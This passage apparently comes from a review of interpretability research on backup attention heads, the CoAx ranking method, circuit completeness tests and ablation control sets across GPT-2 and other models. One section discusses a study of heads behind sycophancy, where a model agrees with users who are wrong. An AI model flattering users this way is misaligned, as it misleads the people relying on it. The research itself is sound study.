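1. They looked for heads that attend from the last position to the right name and whose fixed matrix copies that name to the output.
2. Among these heads, they took the three with the largest direct effects as the primary heads. These were the same three name movers as in 2022.
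3. They discarded heads whose direct effect was too close to that of the weakest primary head, and kept the remaining five weak contributors as the presumed backups.

Three of the five heads are on the 2022 list, and the other two are 11.1 and 11.6. Ahmad and colleagues also count 11.6 as a backup and found that it contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens, which is some independent support for including it.

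| Score | ROC-AUC on the second list |
|---|---|
| Change in direct effect | 0.985 |
| CoAx | 0.983 |
| Co-activation | 0.955 |
| Single ablation | 0.444 |

CoAx does better here than on the original labels, so its success does not depend on labels made by knockout. Gong and colleagues also varied the thresholds in 20 ways, and CoAx's score stayed between 0.970 and 0.992. They then compared the five heads with others from the same layers that had similar ablation effects in the intact model. After they removed the name movers, the direct effects of the five heads rose by an average of 0.187, and those of the comparison heads by 0.047.

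The poor result for single ablation is much less informative. The construction selects heads that contribute little in the intact model, so any score of importance in that model is likely to rank them low, which partly explains a result below 0.5. The five heads are also all in the last three layers, so the layer rule would score about 0.90 on this list too. With only five positives, moving one head from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the ROC-AUC by 0.2. Three of the five heads are also on the first list, so the two tests are not independent.

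### What CoAx needs to be told

CoAx ranks replacements for a primary set of heads, which the analyst must find separately. In the IOI circuit, direct effects identify the name movers easily. Primary heads would be harder to find in a circuit where they act mainly by directing other heads. The primary set does not need to be complete. CoAx still scores 0.94 when the set contains only one of the three name movers, and 0.97 when it contains two. Adding unrelated heads does more harm than leaving name movers out.

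CoAx is also fairly insensitive to the prompts. Sixteen prompts are enough for a score of 0.931, and two other sentence patterns give 0.93 and 0.92. But these tests all use one task in one small model, and Gong and colleagues state that documented backup labels exist only for this circuit. A researcher who runs CoAx on a larger model will have no list of known backups to compare the ranking with, and can check the chosen heads only by intervening on them.

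## Tests on whole sets of heads

Ablating the chosen heads one at a time is a poor check, because when one head is removed, another can replace it and hide its effect. Gong and colleagues compared ablating heads separately with ablating them together on the IOI task, measuring how much the logit difference fell from the intact model's 2.57. All their results here and below come only from their preprint.

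| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight labelled backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the losses from removing individual heads roughly add up, and losses for random sets of the same size were also close to additive. Loss beyond the sum appears only when both groups are removed. Removing all the backups causes a loss of 0.30 in the intact model and a further loss of 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 once the name movers are gone.

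Single ablations underestimate the backups' combined effect even in a model without the name movers. In this model, ablating one labelled backup lowers the logit difference by 0.10 on average. The eight separate drops add up to about 0.82, but ablating all eight backups together lowers the logit difference by 1.02, so the backups can partly replace each other as well. With all eleven heads ablated, the logit difference is still 1.27, about half its original value, so other parts of the model must supply what remains.

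### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues had already proposed three criteria for judging a circuit as a whole. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when every head outside circuit C is mean-ablated, and let N be the whole network.

**Faithfulness** requires F(C) to be close to F(N). The gap for the IOI circuit is 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit keeps 26 heads, each only at the token positions where it has a role, for a total of 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

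A circuit can be faithful and still leave out every backup. For example, if either of two identical heads can produce a network's full logit difference of 3.0 on its own, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful.

**Completeness** therefore requires the circuit and the network to stay similar when both suffer the same damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

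|F(C without K) − F(N without K)|

should be small. In the example, let K be the one head in the circuit. The circuit drops to 0, the network stays at 3.0 because the other head still works, and the score is 3.0.

There are too many possible sets K to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried a few dozen at most, chosen in three ways:

- They drew ten sets at random.
- They removed one whole class of heads at a time, such as all the name movers.
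- They ran a greedy search, which built up a set head by head to make the incompleteness score as large as possible, and repeated it to get ten sets.

The random sets and the whole classes gave only small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Although the circuit reproduces 87% of the model's performance when intact, it can therefore differ from the model by nearly the full original logit difference once certain heads are removed. These sets mostly mixed heads from different classes, and the researchers left explaining them to future work.

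A greedy search looks for large gaps, so 3.09 is not an estimate of the typical gap. But the criterion must hold for every K, so one large gap is enough to fail it.

A simpler circuit, with no backups or negative name movers, serves as a comparison. It scores slightly better on faithfulness, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46 for the circuit that includes them, but removing random sets or whole classes of heads easily shows that it is incomplete. Without the name movers, the simpler circuit has no heads that copy the right name, while the full model keeps about 95% of its logit difference. The greedy search found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits. Adding the backups and negative name movers therefore fixed the failures that were easy to find but left the worst ones about as bad.

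**Minimality** guards against the opposite mistake, a circuit padded with irrelevant heads. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. This is the conditional effect of v inside the circuit. A backup can pass because the researcher may remove the heads it backs up first. For most heads, Wang and colleagues used the other members of the head's own class as K, and for some they had to choose more carefully. Every head then changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, or about 0.04. That is a low bar, since the researcher can pick a different K for each head. Passing it shows that a head matters in at least one damaged version of the circuit, and for some heads the effect was small even there.

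### Completing the circuit

Gong and colleagues took the eight highest-ranked heads from each of several methods and tested each set in three ways. They added the set to a circuit without backups, froze it after removing the name movers, and ablated it together with the name movers. In the table, lower incompleteness and lower knockout distance are better, but neither a higher nor a lower freezing loss is simply better.

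| Set of eight heads | Labelled backups in the set | Incompleteness | Freezing loss | Knockout distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled backups | 8 | 0.300 | 0.57 | 0 |
| CoAx | 4 | 0.236 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| CoAx with division instead of subtraction | 5.75 | 0.258 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Conditional energy | 1 | 0.181 | 0.03 | 1.71 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 0.403 | 1.97 | 1.79 |
| AtP\* (GradDrop only) | 0 | 0.309 | 1.36 | 2.70 |
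| Random | 0.25 | 0.499 | 0.27 | 1.24 |

The counts of labelled backups are averages over four prompt samples.

The completion test is a narrower version of the completeness criterion. It uses a single set K, the three name movers, and compares losses instead of levels. If r(C) is the logit difference that circuit C loses when the name movers are removed, then

incompleteness = |r(N) − r(C)|

The circuit without backups scores 0.474. Adding the labelled backups lowers this to 0.300, and adding the CoAx heads lowers it to 0.236, while adding random heads gives 0.499. The improvement from CoAx is well outside the variation between prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.211 to 0.266 relative to the circuit without backups and 0.226 to 0.300 relative to the circuit with random heads.

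Conditional energy has the smallest gap, 0.181, but is much worse than CoAx at finding the labelled backups. The AtP\* set contains none of the labelled backups but does about as well as the full list of them. Evidently, a set of heads can close the gap without being the backups. Gong and colleagues accept this for conditional energy and treat the completion test and the identity of the heads as separate criteria.

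This can happen because the formula compares only the size of two losses, so any heads that reduce the circuit's loss will improve the score. These heads may copy the right name once the name movers are removed, or they may just lower the logit difference while the name movers are still working, so removing the name movers lowers it by less.

A circuit with no heads loses nothing when the name movers are removed, so its incompleteness equals the whole model's loss from removing them. That loss is 0.28 under zero ablation. If it is similar under the mean ablation used in this test, the empty circuit would score about 0.28, slightly better than the circuit with all eight labelled backups. An incompleteness score therefore needs a faithfulness score beside it to show whether the circuit does the task.

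### Freezing the heads that respond

Freezing tests whether particular heads carry out the repair. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and then held a set of heads at their outputs from the intact model, so these heads could not respond to the ablation. The freezing loss is the further drop in logit difference that freezing causes.

Freezing the heads differs from ablating them. Suppose a backup head writes 0.5 in the intact model and 1.7 once the primary head is ablated. Ablating the backup as well removes the full 1.7, but freezing it at 0.5 removes only the 1.2 increase.

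Freezing the labelled backups caused a drop of 0.57 ± 0.09, which confirms that their response supports the model's answer after the name movers are removed. The drop is about half the 1.11 rise in their direct effects, but it doesn't measure their share of the repair, because the rest of the model can also change in response to the freezing.

The response builds up gradually. In a separate experiment, the researchers scaled down the name movers' outputs in four equal steps and measured the average loss from ablating one labelled backup at each stage. It rose from 0.047 in the intact model through 0.062, 0.076 and 0.090 to 0.104. The increases are nearly equal, so the results lie close to the straight line that Ahmad and colleagues predict, though again only as an average over eight heads.

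The CoAx heads had a freezing loss of 0.90 ± 0.07, higher than that of the labelled backups. The co-activation heads had the largest loss, at 1.97 ± 0.06, and random sets averaged 0.27 ± 0.37. A larger loss does not mean a better match to the backups, because the loss includes every kind of helpful response. When a head stops suppressing the right answer, freezing it restores the suppression and produces as much loss as freezing a substitute whose contribution had grown by the same amount.

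The ranking by change in direct effect illustrates the problem. It places the negative name mover 10.7 near the top, and its top eight heads have a freezing loss of 1.62, nearly three times that of the labelled backups. Freezing 10.7 at its intact output keeps it suppressing "Mary" at full strength after the name movers that promote "Mary" have been removed.

CoAx also misses 0.57 by slightly more than the random average does (0.33 versus 0.30). The labels aren't exhaustive, so a loss above 0.57 may also reflect real repair by heads outside the list. The freezing result therefore supports the claim that some CoAx heads take part in the repair, but it can't show that they are the backups.

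The comparison also depends on layer order, because heads in layers 0 to 9 cannot respond to the loss of the name movers and freezing them does nothing. Of the 141 candidates, only the 23 in layers 10 and 11 can produce a freezing loss. A random set of eight contains one or two of these on average, which helps to explain its low average loss and wide spread. The near-zero loss for conditional energy would follow if most of its heads were in earlier layers. The labelled backups' loss of 0.57 comes from at most six of the eight heads, since 9.0 and 9.7 cannot respond.

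The test on the second reference list was better controlled. The freezing loss was 0.514 for the list's five presumed backups and 0.134 for the comparison heads. Gong and colleagues had matched the comparison heads by layer, so layer position can't explain the difference.

### Does the joint knockout match?

In the third test, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers together with each set of eight heads. They compared each resulting model with one in which they had ablated the name movers and the labelled backups. The knockout distance in the table is the absolute difference between the two models' logit differences, averaged over prompts. They also compared the two models' next-word predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

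The paper says that the CoAx set "closely matches" the labelled knockout, citing a distance of 0.99 in logit difference and an output divergence of 0.17. The random sets had a distance of 1.24 and a divergence of 0.47. The CoAx set is reliably closer than the random sets in logit difference, by 0.248 (95% interval 0.158 to 0.336), but this reduces the distance by only a fifth.

CoAx's knockout distance of 0.99 is barely below the minimum for a method that chose eight heads with no effect, so on this measure "closely matches" is too strong. As reported at the start of this section, ablating the name movers alone lowers the logit difference by 0.28, and ablating them with the labelled backups lowers it by 1.30. Ablating the name movers with eight heads that have no effect would therefore leave the average logit difference 1.02 higher than the labelled knockout does. The knockout distance would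 be at least 1.02, because an average of absolute differences can't be smaller than the difference between the averages.

The output divergence supports the phrase better. For scale, moving two equally likely words to probabilities of 77% and 23% gives a divergence of about 0.17, and moving them to 89% and 11% gives about 0.47. The version of CoAx that divides the two effects comes even closer, with a divergence of 0.07. The model also gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on a similar share of prompts, 78% after the CoAx knockout and 71% after the labelled one.

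One might expect CoAx to do better on output divergence than on logit difference, because it ranks heads by their effect on the whole distribution. Two knockouts can change the probabilities of most words similarly but change the relative probabilities of "Mary" and "John" differently.

The test does detect sets whose removal merely damages the model. After the AtP\* knockout, the model prefers the right name on only 18% of prompts, so a researcher who judged the sets by damage would rank AtP\* first, but its distance of 2.70 is the largest in the table. A further check is how much each knockout changes the model's predictions on unrelated passages. The divergence from the intact model's predictions is 0.09 for the labelled set, 0.14 for CoAx, 0.24 for random sets and 0.47 for AtP\*.

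### Predicting repair after other removals

All of these tests remove the name movers. Gong and colleagues also tested whether CoAx predicts which heads do the repair when other parts of GPT-2 small are missing. They used four primary sets: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the induction heads and the duplicate-token heads, which detect that a token has occurred before. They tested each set with three prompt forms, making twelve cases.

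In each case, they calculated the CoAx scores on one group of prompts and used another group to measure the freezing loss of each candidate head individually. For the name movers and S-inhibition heads, they measured the loss on the IOI task. For the other two sets, they measured how well the model continued a random sequence it had already seen once.

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings of heads was positive in 11 of the 12 cases. This correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

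| Primary set removed | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.204 |
| Induction heads | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.066 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.030 |
| Average of the four | 0.123 |

The overall average correlation is 0.123, with a 95% interval of 0.047 to 0.201. Leaving out any one of the four primary sets keeps the average between 0.096 and 0.154, so there is some agreement that doesn't depend on a single set. But the correlation is weak, and there is almost none for the duplicate-token heads. The count of 11 out of 12 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the three cases for each primary set share the same heads and most of the same mechanism.

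The correlation may be weak partly because it includes heads that can't respond. Of the 141 candidates, 118 come too early in the model to respond when the name movers are removed, so their true repair is zero. CoAx still gives them different scores, which weakens the correlation even if CoAx ranks the other 23 heads correctly. A correlation among those 23 alone would be more informative. The results also give no figure for any other method, so they don't show whether CoAx predicts repair better than single ablation does.

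The researchers also ran a completion test on eight models outside the GPT-2 family, and the results depend heavily on which heads serve as controls.

### Group ablations in vision-language models

Other researchers have found large differences between ablating heads together and ablating them one at a time, without setting out to study backup heads. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, worked with models that take both images and text. They showed a model a picture of, say, a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is, so the model had to answer from what it learned in training rather than from the picture.

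The researchers used activation patching to find the heads that most influenced which colour the model named. They then zero-ablated these heads, one at a time and all together, on examples the intact model had answered correctly. A "flip" is an example where ablation changed the answer to the colour in the picture.

| Model | Heads in the group | Flips, whole group ablated | Flips, leading head ablated |
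|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 18.1% |

When the models were asked instead for the colour of the strawberry in the picture, ablating the same groups changed at most 7.5% of their answers, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the group effect.

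In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the examples that flipped under the group ablation did not flip under any single-head ablation. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group effect. Lietzow and colleagues describe this as redundancy and call the examples that no single-head ablation flipped "compensated".

The figures show that single ablations would miss most of the effect in Qwen-VL 7B, but they don't show that one head makes up for another, because a flip occurs only when the logit difference crosses zero. Suppose the remembered colour leads by 3 with all heads intact, and five heads each independently contribute 1 to that lead. Ablating any one of them leaves a lead of 2 and no flip, while ablating all five produces a deficit of 2 and a flip. This measure would count the example as compensated even though no head responded to the loss of another.

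The single ablations in these models fit that account, since they lowered the remembered colour's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 even when the answer stayed the same. Qwen-VL 7B may simply spread the work over 21 heads, while PaliGemma 3B relies mostly on one. Testing for backup would require comparing the drop in logit difference when the heads are ablated together with the sum of the drops when each is ablated alone, as in the table for the IOI heads.

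### When a joint effect is smaller than the sum

In a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) claim to have found heads that back each other up. For *Gotta Catch them all*, they prompted Gemma-2-9B-it to agree in three styles and found 26 heads that mattered more for one style, a warm agreement that puts social harmony first, than for the other two.

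Jain and colleagues ablated some of these heads in pairs. For certain pairs, removing both heads did little more damage than removing one. A joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects fits heads that work in series. Jain and colleagues instead attribute the result to the heads compensating for one another, but mutual backup would make the joint effect larger than the sum, as it was for the name movers and their backups.

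The pair described as synergistic, heads 22.9 and 22.3, is a better candidate for redundancy. Removing both heads did substantially more damage than removing either one, but this is weak evidence, since the same would be true of two heads with independent effects. A test for redundancy has to compare the damage from removing both heads with the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. Both heads are in layer 22, so removing one can't change the other's output. If they are redundant, it must be because later components need only one of them.

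Another difficulty is that the study scores head ablations by KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads push the same logit equally in the same direction, removing both produces about four times the divergence of removing one, or twice the sum of their separate scores, even though their effects on the logit add. If they push in opposite directions, the joint divergence can fall to zero. So a joint score above or below the sum may reflect only the directions in which the two heads write.

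Jain and colleagues also report that ablating all the heads most important for this style of agreement at once disrupts less than 5% of the layer's causal effect. They take this to mean that the heads are part of a broader distributed computation. It could equally mean that the heads contribute little, or that later components repair the damage. Distinguishing these explanations would require ablating or freezing the later components while the heads are ablated, and measuring the result in logits.

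## Choosing the control set: random, matched and hand-annotated heads

Ablating any heads can harm a model, so researchers ablate a control set of other heads in the same way and compare the results. Each method of choosing the control set rules out only some explanations of the result.

| Control set | How researchers draw it | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | The same number of heads from anywhere in the model | Removing any heads in this number has this effect | The effect comes from the layers the chosen heads are in |
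| Layer-matched | The same number from each layer, leaving out the chosen heads | Any heads in these layers would do | The chosen heads matter for every task, not just this one |
| Attention-matched | Heads that also attend about as much to some part of the input | Any heads that attend there would do | The chosen heads differ in general importance |
| Damage-matched | Random sets whose removal costs about as much | Any equally harmful removal would do | The two sets do their harm in different ways |
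| Role-matched | Heads with the same function, identified by hand labels or attention patterns | Any heads of this type would do | The controls are backups for the chosen heads |

Researchers can match control heads on several properties at once. For the five presumed backups on their second reference list, Gong and colleagues chose comparison heads matched by layer and by ablation effect in the intact model. After the name movers were removed, ablating the presumed backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.197, whereas ablating the comparison heads raised it by 0.062. Matching on intact effects matters because the two groups then have similar ablation effects until the primary heads are removed.

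### Random draws and how much they vary

Heads chosen uniformly at random are the easiest control to beat. Most heads have little to do with any one narrow task, so ablating almost any relevant set will hurt performance more. In the preprint by Gong and colleagues, ablating three random heads on the IOI task raised the logit difference by 0.15 on average, while ablating the three name movers lowered it by 0.28.

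Layer-matched heads are a better comparison because layers differ in how much they affect the output. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) used them together with an upper bound, obtained by ablating every head in the same layers. In a 51-million-parameter model trained to recall a code word from earlier in the text, ablating four first-layer heads cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. Ablating four others from that layer left it at 85%, and ablating all 16 cut it to 13%. The first four heads therefore account for nearly everything the layer contributes to the task. Ablating them one at a time lowered accuracy by a total of 37 percentage points, while ablating them together lowered it by 69, so they also seem to compensate for one another.

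A layer-matched control cannot show whether heads in other layers matter just as much. Xu retrained the same small model from a different random starting point and identified four heads in its last two layers. Ablating them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%, while ablating random heads from the same layers left it at 52%. But ablating the four first-layer heads identified in the original model cut it to 25%. The layer-matched comparison alone would have suggested that Xu had found the heads responsible, even though the first-layer heads were equally important. This result needs repeating, because the caption of a summary figure in the same paper describes ablating another model's heads as having no effect.

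Xu's main experiments used one random draw of heads for each condition. An appendix adds eight more draws for three larger models, each from the same layers as the model's induction heads. The table shows accuracy after ablating the drawn heads. The task, which induction heads perform, is to continue a random sequence in which an earlier pair of tokens starts to repeat.

| Model | Nothing ablated | Original draw | Mean of eight more draws | Range of the eight |
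|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

In Pythia 1B, ablating the chosen set of 11 induction heads reduced accuracy to zero. Ablating the original draw of 11 other heads raised accuracy almost ninefold, while ablating another draw reduced it to 0.65%. Depending on the draw, a researcher could conclude that removing ordinary heads improves the model or that the induction heads are barely special. Xu tested several suspicious heads from the original draw separately, but none reproduced the increase.

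All nine results for OLMo 1B are close together, so one draw would have been enough, but Xu could only learn that by making the others. The variation in Pythia 1B also casts some doubt on the main result for that model, which compares a smaller set of three induction heads with a single random draw.

### When the control set contains backups

Redundancy creates a problem that more random draws cannot solve. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the name movers are special and uses the eight labelled backups as a role-matched control. Gong and colleagues found that removing either group alone lowered the logit difference by nearly the same amount (0.28 and 0.30). The sets differ in size, but the obvious reading is that the name movers matter no more than some other heads that copy names.

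That reading is wrong about both groups, because each covers for the other. Ablating them together costs 1.30.

Backups can also get into a control set by accident. Two name movers are in layer 9 and one is in layer 10. The ten other heads in layer 9 include two labelled backups, and the eleven others in layer 10 include four. A random layer-matched triple therefore has a 60% chance of containing at least one labelled backup, compared with 16% for three heads drawn from anywhere in the model. Matching by layer makes contamination more likely here because the backups are concentrated in the same layers as the name movers.

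Something similar may have happened in Xu's test of OLMoE. Ablating its four strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from 4.80% to zero, but ablating four random heads from the same layers reduced it to 1.30%. Xu attributes this to those layers containing many other heads related to induction.

The extra draws in the table above give some support to this. To identify induction heads, Xu measured how many times more strongly each head attends to the token it should copy than to an average token. The four strongest heads had ratios above 50, so the control could include heads just below that. The draws in the table came from a version with a cutoff of 10, which excluded these weaker induction heads from the controls. None of those nine draws lowered OLMoE's accuracy below 3.85%. The two versions also remove different numbers of heads from different layers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

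#### Testing a control set by joint ablation

A researcher can check for this problem with three ablation runs in addition to the intact one. Let S be the chosen heads, C the control set and L the loss in logit difference:

1. Ablate S alone and record L(S).
2. Ablate C alone and record L(C).
3. Ablate both and record L(S and C).
4. Calculate the interaction, L(S and C) − L(S) − L(C).

An interaction near zero suggests that the two sets work independently on this task, although effects of opposite sign can cancel. For the name movers and the labelled backups, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, so the backups are a contaminated control.

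Heads that suppress the right answer can also produce a positive interaction, so the researcher should also check the control's conditional effect, L(S and C) − L(S). This effect is large for heads that support the answer once the chosen heads are removed (1.02 for the labelled backups) and near zero for heads that suppress the answer only while the chosen heads are working.

The test needs a measure in which independent effects add up, such as the logit difference. The researcher should also run the test on each random draw separately, because averaging over 20 draws could hide a few that contain backup heads.

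Discarding every control that fails the test would leave only heads with no connection to the chosen set, which are again easy to beat. The researcher can instead ablate the known backups in both arms of the comparison. With the labelled backups removed, the performance drop from ablating the name movers is 1.30 − 0.30 = 1.00 instead of 0.28, and the researcher can compare this with the drop from ablating other heads in the same damaged model. The result measures how much the name movers contribute when the known replacements are unavailable, which differs from what the intact model loses without them.

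### Removing the wrong primary heads

CoAx ranks heads by how much their ablation effect grows once the name movers are removed, but the same backups might rank highly if any three equally harmful heads were removed. To test this with damage-matched controls, Gong and colleagues repeated the procedure with other heads in place of the name movers and checked how well the resulting rankings recovered the eight labelled backups. These results come only from their preprint.

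| Heads removed as the primary set | Loss in logit difference | ROC-AUC for the labelled backups |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.28 | 0.941 |
| Random heads with similar damage | 0.30 | 0.426 |
| Random heads | −0.15 | 0.492 |
| Different heads from the same layers | 0.09 | 0.536 |
| S-inhibition heads | 1.31 | 0.688 |
| Induction heads | 1.34 | 0.359 |

None of the substitute groups gives results close to those of the name movers. The S-inhibition and induction heads belong to the same circuit as the name movers, and removing either group does more than four times as much damage, so neither damage nor relevance to the task is enough to make a group a good substitute. The S-inhibition heads come closest, plausibly because they direct where the name movers attend and removing them disrupts the same part of the circuit.

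Gong and colleagues then used a stricter match, keeping the 16 of 5,000 random triples that were closest to the name movers in loss of logit difference, size of the change in the whole output distribution, and average layer. On two new sets of prompts, these triples had mean ROC-AUCs of 0.397 and 0.405, compared with 0.944 and 0.934 for the name movers.

This is good evidence that the CoAx ranking depends on which heads are removed. It also suggests that CoAx doesn't work just by favouring late heads, which was a concern because a rule that simply favours the last three layers scores about 0.91 on the benchmark. If CoAx worked that way, it would score about as well whichever triple was removed.

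Two sets of heads matched on damage can still need very different amounts of compensation from backups when removed. The name movers' loss of 0.28 is what remains after other heads have compensated for most of the 2.52 the name movers write. A random triple whose removal causes the same loss may write much less and need little compensation. Matching on the output distribution has the same weakness, since it also measures the change after compensation. Matching on direct effect would be fairer, but probably no other three heads in GPT-2 small write nearly as much towards the right name.

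Matching the average layer is also looser than matching each layer. Heads in layers 8, 9 and 11 have the same average layer as two heads in layer 9 and one in layer 10, but different heads can respond when each set is removed. The control that matches each layer has the largest standard deviation in the table, 0.196 across four prompt samples.

The 2022 labels come from removing these same three name movers, so there was also no particular reason to expect other triples to recover them. A more general test would measure whether each wrong triple has backups of its own and whether CoAx can find them. The closest existing test removed four different groups of heads and found only weak agreement between CoAx scores and measured repair.

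In practice, a partly wrong primary set is a more likely problem. When Gong and colleagues added one, two, three or four unrelated heads to the name movers, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.92, 0.84, 0.81 and 0.74. Leaving out name movers did not lower it, so at least on this task, it is safer to leave a head out of the primary set when its membership is in doubt.

### Induction heads as controls in eight models

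No other model has a list of labelled backups, so Gong and colleagues needed another way to test CoAx outside the GPT-2 family. They used induction heads in eight models of 160 million to 8 billion parameters. The setup was the same for each model:

1. On 32 repeated random sequences, identify the induction heads by their attention patterns. The top four are the primary set.
2. On 16 other sequences, use CoAx to choose ten of the remaining heads.
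3. On 64 new sequences, ablate the primary set together with the ten heads and measure how far the log-probability of the right next token falls.
4. Divide this fall by the average fall for the primary set plus ten random heads, over five draws.

A score of 1 means that removing the chosen heads does no more harm than removing random ones. The role-matched control is the next ten induction heads in the same model. The table also includes two of the other methods tested, single ablation and AtP\* (one of the gradient methods). The last row is calculated from the scores above it, and only its CoAx value appears in the preprint.

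| Model | CoAx | Next induction heads | Single ablation | AtP\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 1.91 | 2.04 | 1.89 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 4.87 | 6.56 | 4.41 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.74 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 6.94 | 8.76 | 7.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.50 | 2.74 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 22.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 4.05 | 2.55 | 3.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 1.84 | 3.82 | 2.11 |
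| Average over six model families | 6.70 | 3.75 | 4.20 | 6.86 |
| Same average without Qwen | 3.55 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 3.76 |

CoAx beats random heads on all eight models, but so does every other method in the table, including single ablation, which according to the preprint cannot detect dormant backups. Random heads are therefore too weak a control here to distinguish CoAx from simpler methods.

CoAx beats the next induction heads on only five of eight models, a split that could easily arise by chance. Its higher average depends on Qwen, where both CoAx and AtP\* score about 22. Without Qwen, the next induction heads do slightly better than CoAx on average, and single ablation does best. These results therefore give little reason to prefer CoAx to taking the next heads of the same type.

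CoAx may still have found backups. The next induction heads are plausible backups themselves, so even a perfect method might choose many of the same heads and tie with this control. Gong and colleagues do not report how many heads the two sets share.

The score also doesn't distinguish a backup from a head that was important all along, because it measures only the harm after a joint ablation. The same researchers rejected damage as a criterion in their IOI tests. For the eight models, they would also need to ablate each set of ten heads with the primary set intact. Ablating a set of backups would do much more harm with the primary induction heads gone than with them intact.

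### Hand-annotated heads as a reference

Researchers also use hand-annotated heads as a reference, by counting how many of the heads a method selects already have a documented role. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) applied this check to a method that trains a model to perform a behaviour through fewer connections. Each round removes the least important connections, then trains a small add-on so that the model reproduces its original outputs through the remaining ones. If task accuracy or general language ability falls too far, the method undoes the round.

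On the IOI task, the condensed circuit has 24 heads, of which 17 (71%) have documented roles. A circuit of comparable accuracy in the untrained model needs 61 heads, of which 25 (41%) have documented roles. The larger circuit therefore includes a greater share of undocumented heads, but it also contains nearly all of the 26 documented heads in the original IOI circuit, while the condensed circuit misses nine of them.

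Neither count measures how well a method handles backups. A search for the smallest working circuit can discard a real backup without losing accuracy, so Senthil Kumar describes the result as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it. Unlabelled heads are not necessarily mistakes, because the labels are not exhaustive.

The same study shows how much a result can depend on the control. Across four behaviours and eight models, circuits found by removing connections in random order were 103 times the size of the condensed circuits. Those found by integrated gradients were 8.1 times as large, and those found by the same search without the training step were 7.4 times as large. Only the last comparison isolates the effect of training. Most of the 103-fold difference comes from using a sensible ranking of connections instead of a random one.

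### Visual heads and 250 random draws

The most thorough comparison of control sets comes from research on models that process both images and text. Researchers look for attention heads that focus on the part of an image a question is about, since these might help explain a model's answers or reduce its errors. They usually rank heads by attention and then test the top ones by intervening on them. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) examines how the ranking and the intervention each affect the conclusion.

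They varied the ranking in three ways. The question identified its target either by position ("the third panel") or by description ("the truck"). The attention came from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the question, or from the tokens of the answer. The images were either comics or photographs. This gave 12 settings, and for each they took the top 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, about 9% of the total.

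Each set then went through two tests:

- **Steering** shows the model a grid of four pictures and forces the heads to attend to one of them. The score is the probability of the right answer when the heads attend to the right picture, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one.
- **Necessity** stops the heads from attending to the image at all. The score is the resulting fall in the probability of the right answer, minus the fall for an image that does not contain the answer.

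Every set had 20 layer-matched controls. Kadir and Sonntag drew another 20 that also matched each head's level of attention to images. They sorted the heads into five bands by image attention and replaced each chosen head with one from the same layer and band, or from the nearest band if that band had no heads left. For steering, they also drew control sets from anywhere in the model.

#### Steering

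No chosen set steered the model reliably better than its layer-matched controls. The chosen sets' 12 scores ranged from −0.30 to +0.17, while individual layer-matched draws ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. A set of 100 heads not selected as visual could therefore steer the model far better than any chosen set, or slightly further in the wrong direction than the worst one.

Two earlier studies of visual heads each compared their heads with a single random set. Given this spread, one draw could make the same heads look excellent or worthless. An unlucky comparison might also go unnoticed. On a separate group of 11 tasks, for example, the top 20 heads from one of the published rankings had a steering score of 0.139, well above zero, but one set of layer-matched random heads scored 0.102, or 73% as much.

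The conclusion about steering depends partly on the control. Four of the 12 settings beat all 20 attention-matched draws, which is surprising because a closer match should normally be harder to beat. The attention-matched controls varied about as widely as the layer-matched ones, and their averages ranged from −0.29 to +0.43 between settings. Image attention also did not predict how well a random set steered, so there was little reason to expect matching on it to make the comparison more precise.

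#### Necessity

The necessity test separated the settings much better. All four sets ranked by attention from the question beat all 20 layer-matched draws and all 20 attention-matched draws. Two of the four used descriptions as questions. For these, Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 layer-matched sets, and both chosen sets beat every one. The two sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, which are 17 and 19 standard deviations above the controls' average.

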